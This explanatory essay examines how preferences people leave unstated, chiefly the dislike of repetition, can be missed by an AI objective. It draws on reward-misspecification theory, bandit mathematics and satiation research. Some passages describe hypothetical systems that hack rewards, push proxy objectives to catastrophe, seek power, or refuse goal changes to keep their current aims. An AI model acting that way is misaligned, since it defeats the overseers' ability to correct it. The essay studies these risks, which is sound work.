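# Specifying everyday human preferences, such as the dislike of repetition, as AI objectives

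## The preference for variety and how an objective can leave it out

People have many preferences that they seldom put into words. Most people would not want to eat the same dish or relive the same day forever, however good it was, but few would think to mention this when giving an instruction. An AI system's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to bring about, and that objective may omit preferences that nobody states. Writers have used the dislike of repetition as an example of this problem since at least 2009.

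In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published the essay *Value is Fragile*. He asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind uses the rest of time, and everything within its reach, to replay "a single highly optimized experience". It never moves on because the experience is the best one available by every standard it still holds.

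The claim is narrower than the title suggests. Yudkowsky writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. He gives two further candidates. One is a mind that pursues the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without the discovery or the friend. The other is a system that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he does not know whether this is possible. He leaves a full defence of the claim for another time, saying it rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts. The thought experiment is therefore an illustration, and it persuades only readers who agree that the endless replay would be close to worthless.

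### Basic terms

Suppose a family buys a household assistant that plans and cooks dinner. The objective is good dinners, and the designer expresses it as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step, in this case each evening. Lasagne gets 9 and curry gets 8, the scores the family gave when it had eaten neither dish for weeks. A policy is a rule that determines what the assistant does in each situation, such as "cook lasagne every night" or "alternate the two". Optimisation is the search for the policy with the largest total reward.

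Over thirty evenings, serving lasagne, rated 9, every night scores 30 × 9 = 270. Alternating it with a dish rated 8 scores 15 × 9 + 15 × 8 = 255, so the assistant cooks lasagne every night. Now suppose the family enjoys a dish 4 points less when they ate it the night before. This drop is usually called satiation, and enjoyment tends to recover after a break. The thirty lasagnes are then worth only 9 + 29 × 5 = 154 to the family, while alternating is still worth 255. The assistant correctly found the plan with the highest score, but the designer had left the effect of repetition out of the scoring.

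The family might want variety for either of two reasons. They might want it because a mixed diet is healthier. Variety would then be an instrumental preference, something people want as a means to something else, and a lasagne fortified with the missing nutrients would satisfy it. Or they might simply not want the same dinner again. That would be a terminal preference, something people want for its own sake, and fortifying the lasagne would not satisfy it. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky holds that humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even if this desire first evolved as a means of exploring.

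An observer may be unable to tell whether someone chooses a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she loves ice cream and is worried about her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

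Their example also shows how much harm this confusion can do. An agent moves between a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth some large number M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. If the reward function wrongly credits the stepping stone with as little as M/20, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. By the human's own values, that earns −1 at every step, the worst average possible. So an objective can produce endless repetition by mistakenly rewarding a means, as well as by leaving something out.

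### Why the preference goes unstated

In an ordinary household, meals vary without anyone planning it, because the cook gets bored too, the shop runs out of things, or somebody comes back from holiday with a recipe. A family that has never eaten the same dinner thirty nights in a row has never complained about it, so a designer who goes through the family's past complaints will find none about repeated dinners.

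Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that we easily forget such preferences because our surroundings already satisfy them. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. She has to specify what the robot should do and also the much larger set of things it should not do. They compare this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, which is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

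An objective can affect things it doesn't mention. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes that an objective that covers only moving a box may implicitly express indifference to a vase. Indifference here means that two courses of action that differ only in the state of the vase receive the same score, so if breaking the vase saves one step, breaking it scores higher.

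In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this effect is likely when the system pushes the stated variables to unusual values, and less clear when they need only reach plausible ones. If lasagne scores highest, a household assistant that must serve the highest-scoring dinner has good reason to settle on it, while one that need only serve a dinner scoring at least 7 has no particular reason to do so.

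Many everyday wishes go unstated in the same way. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built a test of AI agents around them:

- A person who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still expect emergency contacts to get through.
- A request to delete old documents to free up space does not extend to active projects or to files with no backup.
- Somebody who forwards a project thread to a new vendor does not mean to send the internal remarks about pricing along with it.

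Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through 205 simulated scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of them. This result probably overstates how often such agents fail in ordinary use, since the scenarios were limited to those that at least one leading model had failed, and developers have released stronger models since. Unwanted repetition is also harder to spot than the failures in these examples. Deleting the only copy of a file is a single event that somebody will notice, whereas lasagne can be served too often without any one dinner being a mistake.

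### When an omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalised Russell's observation as a theorem. They model the world as a list of attributes that people value, with limited resources to divide among them. The system is given a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

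"Consequences of Misaligned AI" includes variety in its example of a service that recommends content. The service's value to the designer is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and nothing on the others, for a total of 14.1. A service that began with 4 of each, a total of 16, could first climb to about 19.7 by using up spare resources and only later fall below 16, so early results can look like a success.

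*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows that leaving something out of an objective doesn't always do harm. Its example is a world with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty, so true value is also about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each good, for a value of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a value of 4.

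Neth then gives a condition, Actual Balance, under which harm does follow. It holds when some feature the objective doesn't mention is above its minimum today, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Actual Balance is weaker than the condition behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's further result that losses can grow without limit. Their condition requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall very far, and Neth objects that it rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get.

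The least possible variety is the same thing every time. How much people lose when an objective ignores variety therefore depends on what they think of a life like that, and Yudkowsky's thought experiment amounts to the judgement that it is worth almost nothing. Neth's condition holds even if a family judges such a life less harshly, as long as it would rather keep its present cooking than eat any one dish for ever. An assistant that keeps optimising without regard to variety will then eventually leave the family worse off than before.

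Including variety in the objective would not be enough either, because the designer also has to get its weight about right. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that contain every attribute people care about and err only in how they trade one against another. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both attributes are still maximized by giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In general, optimizing a proxy of this kind can reduce value to a given level exactly when some efficient state, one where no attribute can rise without another falling, is that bad by human standards. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not address how likely training is to produce one.

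How much harm such an omission does depends on what the system can do. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the written objective in a way its author did not want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases are harmless. Designers can usually amend the objective, just as the family can complain about the lasagne. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, even though random or simple behaviour would have been safe. The proof assumes that the system fully maximises its objective and that nobody changes the objective. Both assumptions hold for Yudkowsky's replaying mind, but not for a kitchen robot whose owner can reprogram it.

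### Representing, learning and acting on a preference

Building the dislike of repetition into an AI system raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an objective can represent the preference, whether a system can learn it, and whether a system that represents it will act on it.

Representation can fail before anyone picks a number. Take any rule that scores a dinner by the dish alone, and call its highest score m. Cooking the top dish for n nights earns n × m, and no other sequence can earn more, so monotony always comes out best or equal best. Raising the score for curry only changes which dish the assistant repeats. The designer needs a history-dependent reward, in which tonight's number depends on earlier dinners as well as tonight's. That in turn calls for a similarity measure, a rule that decides when two dinners count as the same thing again. (Is spinach lasagne a new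 dish?)

A system that learns preferences from behaviour can't tell why a family eats curry every other night from that pattern alone. The family may dislike repetition, want the nutrients, or be finishing the leftovers. When several preferences would produce the same observations, the preference is unidentifiable from them, and more of the same data will not help. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an irrational agent. This applies to most diners, who are not perfectly rational.

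A system can have accurate information about what people want without using it on their behalf. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, come to encode the preferences of the humans around them. It suggests that they do so because an agent will probably need this knowledge to reach its own goal. The paper proposes extracting the information and building a reward function from it. This step would be pointless if encoding a preference were enough to make an agent act on it. Similarly, the household assistant might correctly predict that the family will dislike a twelfth lasagne, but still cook it if its objective doesn't count their displeasure.

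A designer first has to ask whether the preference needs specifying at all, since a capable system might conceivably come to avoid repetition by itself. If it does, someone has to find out what people want when they want variety, because a rule can't be checked against a wish that nobody has described. The designer can then write a reward by hand and look for the ways it fails, infer the preference from what people do, learn it from their comparisons and ratings, or rely on what a language model has already learned about unstated wishes. People differ over variety, and the same person may want it one day and not another, so someone must also choose which version of the preference the system should serve.

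## Deciding whether the preference has to be specified at all

Nobody would have to specify a dislike of repetition if every capable system developed one by itself. Some critics of Yudkowsky's essays on boredom argued that this would happen. They reasoned that a program that keeps doing the same thing can get stuck and miss better options, so a system that has to do science or build spacecraft will gain from trying new things, whatever its final aim. They regarded boredom as a convergent instrumental goal, one that systems with very different aims would all adopt because it helps achieve almost any aim. On this view, evolution gave humans boredom for the same reason.

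One of their examples was a gold-mining agent that would lose interest in unprofitable research but never tire of digging. They meant it to show that useful boredom, like human boredom, is selective. But the agent gives up an activity only when it stops being profitable, so it would keep digging forever if the gold never ran out.

### Exploring and exploiting

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality has to balance exploring, which means trying something to learn how good it is, against exploiting, which means choosing the best option found so far. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that a capable system will explore, but deny that it needs anything like curiosity or boredom to do so. They argue that it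 can instead estimate the value of information, which is how much better its later choices would be if it knew the answer to a question.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system could learn to investigate odd things without enjoying it, just as a driver doesn't need to enjoy opening car doors. It could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, and then make a habit of checking the ones that take little effort. This is their reply to the worry that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have estimated, as when a curious person digs at an odd patch of soil for no reason and finds treasure.

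The main example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years, and one whole galaxy, trying every plausible kind without repeating any. Once the expected gain from another recipe becomes negligible, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this boring, but none of its preferences make that matter.

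The example explicitly assumes that the system counts cheesecakes weighted by tastiness, that a recipe's tastiness stays the same once learned, and that there is no penalty for boredom. Yudkowsky and Soares call the example a simplification and expect the preferences of real AI systems to be far more complicated.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a system wants only to make titanium cubes and considers becoming one that also seeks happiness. It may correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it declines because it would make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a system with no taste for novelty would not choose to acquire one. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a shorter page of the supplement, adds that an AI that did feel boredom would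 not be bored by the same things as a human.

This argument is strongest for a system that already has a clear goal and reasons well about it, and weaker as a prediction of what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that a system rewarded early on for random exploration might come to want something like exploration for its own sake, much as humans did. They expect this desire to differ from human curiosity and think the system might later replace it with a more efficient calculation.

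### How long exploration lasts

A small model shows how soon exploring stops paying. Suppose the values of the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one trial reveals an option's value exactly, and values never change. A system has T periods. It tries n options once each, then repeats the best of them for the remaining T − n periods. A trial is worth 1/2 on average and the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the expected total is

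n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1).

A perfect total would be T. The expected shortfall is therefore

n/2 + (T + 1)/(n + 1) − 1.

More trials raise the first term and lower the second. The shortfall is smallest when (n + 1)² = 2(T + 1), so the best n is about √(2T) − 1.

For T = 1,000,000 this gives about 1,413 trials, so the system spends over 99.8% of its time repeating one option. The share is lower over short periods. A household assistant choosing 30 dinners would try 7 dishes and serve the best of them on the other 23 evenings. Over 30 years, or about 10,950 dinners, it would try 147 dishes in the first five months and then serve the best one every night after that.

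A system that checks its results as it goes can stop even sooner. With a million periods left, another trial is worthwhile only if the best option so far is below about 0.999. Finding an option above that value takes about 1,000 trials on average.

Real trials are usually noisy, so one bad evening doesn't prove that a dish is bad. Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (Chan and Hu, 2018) reviews the case where each trial either succeeds or fails and an option's value is its chance of success. Berry and colleagues proved in 1997 that if those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no strategy can keep the average total shortfall over T periods below about √(2T) when T is large. For a million periods that is about 1,414, almost the same as the shortfall in the simpler model.

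Two of the strategies that Chan and Hu describe show how much a system loses by never settling on one option. One moves to a new option after every failure and never goes back. Its shortfall over T periods grows like T/log T, which is roughly 72,000 when T is a million. The other follows the same rule until some option succeeds √T times in a row (1,000 times for the same T), then stays with that option permanently. Its shortfall is at most about 2,000. A built-in tendency to keep switching would therefore make the system worse at its task in this setting, and a system that could revise its own methods would have a reason to remove it.

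### When exploring keeps paying

The critics' answer to examples like the cheesecake was that the search ends because the fixed set of recipes runs out, and that a system still exploring a mostly unknown space will keep moving on. They are right that the result depends on the assumptions, so these are worth relaxing.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) distinguishes rewards that change by themselves from rewards that change because of what the learner does. In home cooking, the first happens when the shop stops selling aubergines, and the second when the family tires of lasagne.

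Changes of the first kind restart the search, but the system may still spend most of its time on repetition. Suppose the values of all the options change completely 99 times, at regular intervals, during a million periods. The system then has a hundred stretches of 10,000 periods and makes about 140 trials in each. That is about 14,000 trials in total, which leaves about 98.6% of its time for repetition. The system doesn't need to know in advance when the changes will come. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Suk and Kim, 2025) describes a method that adds up the shortfall as it goes and starts again with fresh options when the total grows larger than would be expected if the values had stayed the same.

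Options that wear out with use make more difference. Suk and Kim report a 2022 result by Kim and colleagues for values that start evenly spread between 0 and 1 and can fall by up to ρ each round. The smallest shortfall a strategy can guarantee over T rounds grows like ρ^(1/3) × T + √T. The first term is proportional to T, so the need to search never fades.

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the system accepts any option within ε of perfect. Finding one takes about 1/ε trials, and the option then takes about ε/ρ periods to lose another ε. Searching therefore lowers the average value per period by about ρ/ε², and using imperfect options lowers it by about ε. These losses are about equal when ε is about ρ^(1/3). If an option loses ρ = 0.001 with each use, the system makes about 10 trials, repeats its choice about 100 times and searches again. If options wear out faster, the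 system repeats each choice fewer times, which is closer to how a family eats.

Competition can also prevent a system from repeating one action. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit anyone who always plays rock, so the safest policy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. The moves then vary, but the policy never changes and produces nothing new after the first few games.

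The strongest case for instrumental boredom is a task with no upper limit on reward. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student who guesses the digits of π and earns more for longer correct guesses. If rewards have a ceiling and the best choice one day is to repeat the digits already known, it is the best choice on every later day too, because repeating them teaches the student nothing that would change the next decision.

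This can fail when the reward has no ceiling. In the example Arumugam and colleagues analyse, a correct guess at the first k numbers of a hidden sequence can add 2ᵏ to the reward, while a wrong guess of that length subtracts half as much. They prove that a system can't be optimal if it stops exploring or if it always explores. They conjecture that over long periods the best policy in this version explores half the time. This supports the critics for some open-ended work, such as mathematics, if the value of that work can keep growing. It doesn't support them for a dinner that the family rates out of ten, because that rating has a ceiling.

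### Whether this is the variety people want

Even where exploration lasts, its purpose differs from that of variety. A family that knows it rates lasagne 9 and curry 8 may still want to alternate them. The assistant would learn nothing by serving curry again, so it would have no reason to do so if it varied meals only to gain information. Much everyday variety consists of returning to things people already know and like. An assistant that explores would instead favour untried dishes, accept many bad ones, and do most of its experimenting at the start.

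Some later commenters argued more broadly that a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have to solve mathematical problems, invent technology and prepare for rivals, and that the story of its work might be more interesting than anything humans have written. That may be true, but the variety would be in the research, which may use only a small part of the system's resources, as the cheesecake example illustrates. An assistant could likewise do fascinating research on sauces and still serve the same dinner every night.

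Wear is the exception, because it can produce the kind of variety people want, including a return to old favourites if their value recovers after a break. This happens only if wear lowers the score, as it would if the score measured the family's enjoyment each evening instead of giving lasagne a fixed 9. In that case, the objective already includes the family's dislike of repetition.

### How much harm a near miss does

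Yudkowsky's thought experiment belongs to a wider argument that human value is fragile, meaning that hard optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a nearly worthless world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay on how far people's own values differ. He describes what he considers the closest thing to a formal case for it, called extremal Goodhart. Within a limited range of options, the right values and the slightly wrong ones mostly agree. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it does, an option's top score by the wrong values is no evidence that it scores well by the right ones.

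Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. For repetition the answer is fairly clear. A score for each dish matches the family's enjoyment on the first night but may not match it on the second. Even an ordinary assistant with two recipes can therefore go wrong by following the score, though it would need much more power to cause a catastrophe that way.

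Cross and colleagues illustrate the effect of optimising power with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1. One of their models represents optimising power as a number k and makes the probability of each outcome proportional to e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for it and all four start out equally likely. With k = 0 the choice is random and the average human value is 0.5. By this formula, the average falls to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50.

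A single wrong value was enough in this example. Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a continuous world, any test that tolerates even slight disagreement will let through some catastrophic proxy. They construct one by adding a narrow spike of value at the worst possible state, though they say it is not a particularly natural proxy. Carlsmith cites a related objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that systems trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose, even though a face without one hardly looks like a face. Training may likewise rarely produce values that are human in every respect except that they lack boredom. However, a designer who scores dishes one at a time will always leave boredom out.

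People also disagree about how bad the result would be. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse a future that repeats the best experiences, and he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth much more than one full of paperclips.

Whether a preference has to be specified depends on the type of system as well as its power. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He grants that slightly wrong values are ruinous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, but developers can instead aim for one that follows instructions and won't resist correction or seize power. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use without matching human judgement on every picture.

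On this view, an assistant can overlook the family's taste for variety and still be safe, because it lets them change the menu. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, it would not be surprising if AI agents were somewhat misaligned, but the argument that they would permanently disempower humanity depends on misalignment in a much stronger sense.

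Carlsmith still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power. Spreading power among several systems does not solve the problem by itself either, because each system could repeat a different thing forever, leaving people with only repetitive options to choose from.

Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend work on quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. Suppose an assistant knows 200 dishes and picks one at random each evening from the top 10%. It would choose among 20 good dishes and repeat the previous night's dish only one time in twenty. The family would get variety without anybody specifying it, but only as a side effect of the random choice. If one of the 20 dishes takes days to cook and the designer responds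 by narrowing the choice to the single best dish, the variety disappears.

### When the preference needs specifying

A designer can leave variety out of the objective when people want it only as a means to something the objective already measures correctly. If the family wants a mixed diet for its nutrients and the assistant scores nutrition correctly, the menu will vary as much as nutrition requires. A separate reward for variety could do harm. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, a small reward for a stepping stone kept the system there and away from the goal.

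A separate term for repetition is also unnecessary if the score already falls when people tire of something, or if they choose each dinner themselves. When the family chooses, they may have a few dull evenings before somebody complains, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a simpler assistant. This works only as long as people notice the repetition and the assistant responds.

The objective needs to account for repetition when people want variety for its own sake, the existing score ignores satiation, and the system plans far ahead with nobody correcting it. Stable surroundings and long plans make the omission worse, because the system then spends a smaller share of its time exploring. A program that plans a year of school lunches from one survey of the children's favourite dishes could meet all these conditions without being superintelligent.

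## Finding out what people want when they want variety

The designer of the school-lunch program might try to fix it by forbidding repetition. Read literally, that rule would stop the kitchen from serving bread or water two days in a row. It would also allow a year of pasta bakes, each with a different herb on top. People happily repeat many things, and they count many slightly different things as the same, so "do not repeat" is a poor description of what they want.

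### Repetitions that people don't mind

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want when they want variety. People repeat the same breathing motions for decades, yet nobody would want to get bored with breathing. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring, even if the pixels had a slightly different colour each time.

Yudkowsky exempts very low-level activities, such as breathing and cell division, from the search for novelty because nobody could avoid repeating them and more interesting activities depend on them. He also exempts very high-level activities tied to our identity or values, such as thinking, because they leave an immense range of particular things to do. A physicist who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and instead believed whatever people post on the forum 4chan, would not be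 better off for the novelty. He thinks people should seek novelty in the activities between these extremes. Roughly, he counts something as novel if it offers something to learn that earlier insights don't cover.

One of his examples shows that whether an activity counts as repetitive depends on the level at which it is described. A conscious chess program is content because every game brings new opponents and positions. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees the same routines evaluate positions and sort moves over and over. Its games are as varied as before, but it can now also describe them as the same process repeated.

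Yudkowsky offers this as an account of how boredom should work in the long run. He expects actual human boredom to respond to cruder cues, such as how predictable or effortful something seems. Commenters on the essay proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something they do only as a means to something else. Few players tire of making Mario jump, because jumping gets him onto the next platform. The rule also covers breathing, thinking and driving to work.

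People's breakfast habits fit the commenters' rule well. Carey Morewedge, a marketing professor, writes in TIME that he and Romain Cadario examined food diaries from 2,624 people in France and 1,275 in the United States. Within a week, 68% of them ate exactly the same breakfast at least twice, but only 9% repeated a dinner. Cadario and Morewedge argue in *Why do people eat the same breakfast every day?* (2022) that people care more about pleasure as the day goes on and therefore seek more variety. The link held when they controlled for the time people spent preparing and eating the meal.

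Cadario and Morewedge also ran an experiment, telling some people to choose an enjoyable breakfast and others a convenient one. Those choosing for enjoyment were 27% more likely to pick a combination they hadn't eaten in the past week. So whether people accept repetition depends on the purpose of the meal as much as on the food. Someone may want the same toast every weekday and something different on Sunday, and the breakfasts recorded in the diaries were more varied at weekends.

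The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky might be describing his own concept of boredom instead of the human one. Hanson wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. He thinks that when they do want novelty, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and not to learn from it. Another commenter replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

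Others brought up people who enjoy bowling, or who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. One defender of Yudkowsky suggested that devoted players notice new details in each race. A critic replied that if "novelty" can cover watching the same film repeatedly, a different word may be needed. If any repetition that people enjoy turns out to contain hidden novelty, a designer can't use the concept to specify in advance which repetitions an assistant should avoid. Hanson's objection also fits the family that alternates two familiar dishes, because the family learns nothing from either.

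### What counts as the same thing

How quickly people tire of a food depends partly on what they call it. In *Reducing Satiation*, Redden (2008) gave people the same assortment of jelly beans under different labels. Their enjoyment fell more slowly when the labels named specific flavours, such as cherry or orange, than when every label was just "jelly bean". Redden repeated the effect across three studies and traced it to attention. Specific labels made people notice the differences between the sweets, so eating them seemed less repetitive. People also tired of nature photographs more slowly under headings like "bird" and "desert" than under "animal" and "nature".

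Finer labels don't always help. *When promoting similarity slows satiation* reports five studies, using music, art and food, in which pointing out similarities between items could slow satiation. The proposed explanation is that people who look for similarities put the whole series into one improvised category, which helps them appreciate its variety. A designer therefore can't predict a label's effect from its specificity alone.

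Psychologists can measure sameness more directly. In the usual method, people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls most for the food they just ate, but it also falls for foods with a similar flavour, texture, shape or smell. Redden (2015) reviews this work in *Desire over Time* and notes that the most important feature varies. It is often flavour. Shoppers, for example, switch between flavours of crisps more than between brands. But in one experiment with bread, shared hardness mattered more than shared flavour.

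This partly answers whether spinach lasagne is a new dish. Someone who has just eaten ordinary lasagne will probably enjoy the spinach version somewhat less than usual, because the two share a texture, a shape and much of their flavour, but will still enjoy it more than a second helping of the original. Sameness is therefore a matter of degree, which a simple list of forbidden repeats can't express.

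Even a change of colour can affect enjoyment over a few minutes. In a 1982 experiment that Redden describes, people grew tired of the colour of the M&M's they had been eating, although all the colours taste alike. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view of the recoloured game, because a person can enjoy a change of colour and still think that a lifetime spent on one game level, in any number of colours, would be a waste.

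Yudkowsky points out that different minds could disagree about what counts as new. Aliens who counted a slightly recoloured game level as new would, from a human point of view, do the same thing forever. Aliens with stricter standards might study one day in the life of one human and never study anyone else. Nothing about the game level determines which standard is correct, so an assistant has to get its similarity measure from the people it serves.

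### How fast liking falls and recovers

Psychologists also call satiation "hedonic decline." *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) groups its causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on what they have already consumed.

Fullness only partly explains why people tire of a food. In his 2015 review, Redden notes that liking for a food can drop within a couple of minutes, too soon for digestion to be the cause, and that the drop doesn't closely follow the number of calories eaten. People also tire of songs and pictures, where fullness plays no part.

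Reflection can change enjoyment even when consumption stays the same. In one experiment that Redden describes, people reported how often they had looked at a beach photo, on a scale designed to make their answer look high or low. Those whose answer looked high enjoyed the photo less the next time. In another, people who imagined eating a cheese cube 30 times grew more tired of cheese than people who imagined moving one. Conversely, people with amnesia, who forget that they have just eaten, show less satiation.

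Liking can fall quickly when repeats come close together. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) cites a 1999 study in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and enjoyed it noticeably less after the sixth. In the paper's own experiment, 106 people each heard nine songs, either their favourite every time or a shuffled mix of their top three. When the songs played back to back, people rated the repeated favourite 4.65 out of 9 and the mix 7.44. With a one-minute gap between songs, the repeated favourite scored higher, at 6.21 against 4.33 for the mix.

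A short break that lets people recover would explain the rise from 4.65 to 6.21. The fall in the score for the mix is harder to explain, since a break should not make three different songs less enjoyable. Perhaps waiting annoyed people. The experiment is good evidence that spacing affects the value of variety, but it does not show that a minute's pause is generally enough to make repetition better.

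Other studies found very different recovery times:

- People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation.
- Dutch participants who ate pasta with a curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks grew considerably tired of it.
- People who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had apparently recovered little after three weeks. Their enjoyment returned fully only if the researchers asked them to recall other artists they had heard in the meantime.

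Repetition can also increase liking. People who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week came to like it more, although they had expected to like it less. An assistant that penalized every repeated dish would therefore drop some foods before the family had time to get used to them.

People also differ in how their enjoyment changes with repetition. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) identifies three patterns: enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops soon after the repetition begins. A person's pattern is fairly stable over time and across different experiences, so their response to one thing helps predict their response to another. It also helps predict whether they will choose to repeat an experience and how long they will wait first. The differences between people are partly related to need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much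 someone enjoys thinking hard.

These patterns make it risky to rely on averages. If one child's enjoyment of a repeated meal stays the same and another's drops immediately, a menu designed for their average may suit neither. But an assistant could learn something about how a new member of the household will react to repeated curries by watching how they react to repeated soups.

### Choosing in advance and choosing at the time

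When people are asked in advance how much variety they want, they tend to ask for more than they turn out to want. Researchers call this diversification bias.

Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, gave 378 students one snack a week for three weeks from a choice of six. Of those who chose all three snacks at the start, 45% picked three different ones, compared with 8% of those who chose one each week. The researchers also asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes would usually have increased variety, since there were six snacks to choose from.

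Read and Loewenstein ruled out several sensible reasons for choosing variety in advance. If students were unsure which snacks they liked, or wanted to find out, tasting samples before choosing should have reduced the variety, but it didn't. If students who chose weekly wanted variety but forgot what they had eaten, reminding them should have increased it, but reminders made no significant difference.

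The researchers proposed two other causes. First, people underestimate the time between repeats. When students planned imaginary snacks for three successive weeks, 43% chose three different ones. Only 26% did when they had just planned snacks for three successive days, which reminded them how much longer a week is. Second, people choose differently when they make several choices at once. One Halloween, all 13 children who chose two chocolate bars at one house took two different kinds. Of 25 children who chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, only 12 took different kinds.

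Asking can also change what people do. Read and Loewenstein had another group of students choose their first snack and predict the next two. These students later chose about as much variety as they had predicted, and 31% chose three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who had made no predictions. The students who predicted seem to have treated their predictions as a plan. A family that fills in a questionnaire about next month's dinners may likewise start following its answers, and the designer would take this as evidence that the answers were right.

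A more varied plan need not be more enjoyable. In *Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001), people chose audio tracks to hear one after another. They were more likely to choose a varied set when they picked all the tracks at once, but they liked the sets with little variety most. Work by Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein suggests that the gap between repeats also matters. Students built a playlist of ten classical pieces, either in advance or as they went along. When the music played without breaks, both groups chose about the same variety. With two-minute breaks, those choosing in advance picked 7.25 different pieces on average, while the others picked 5.77 and enjoyed the music more.

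People also underestimate how much they will enjoy a repeat. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) ran seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low each time, even where enjoyment did fall. Chicago Booth, O'Brien's business school, reports that people who went back to the museum exhibit enjoyed the second visit as much as the first.

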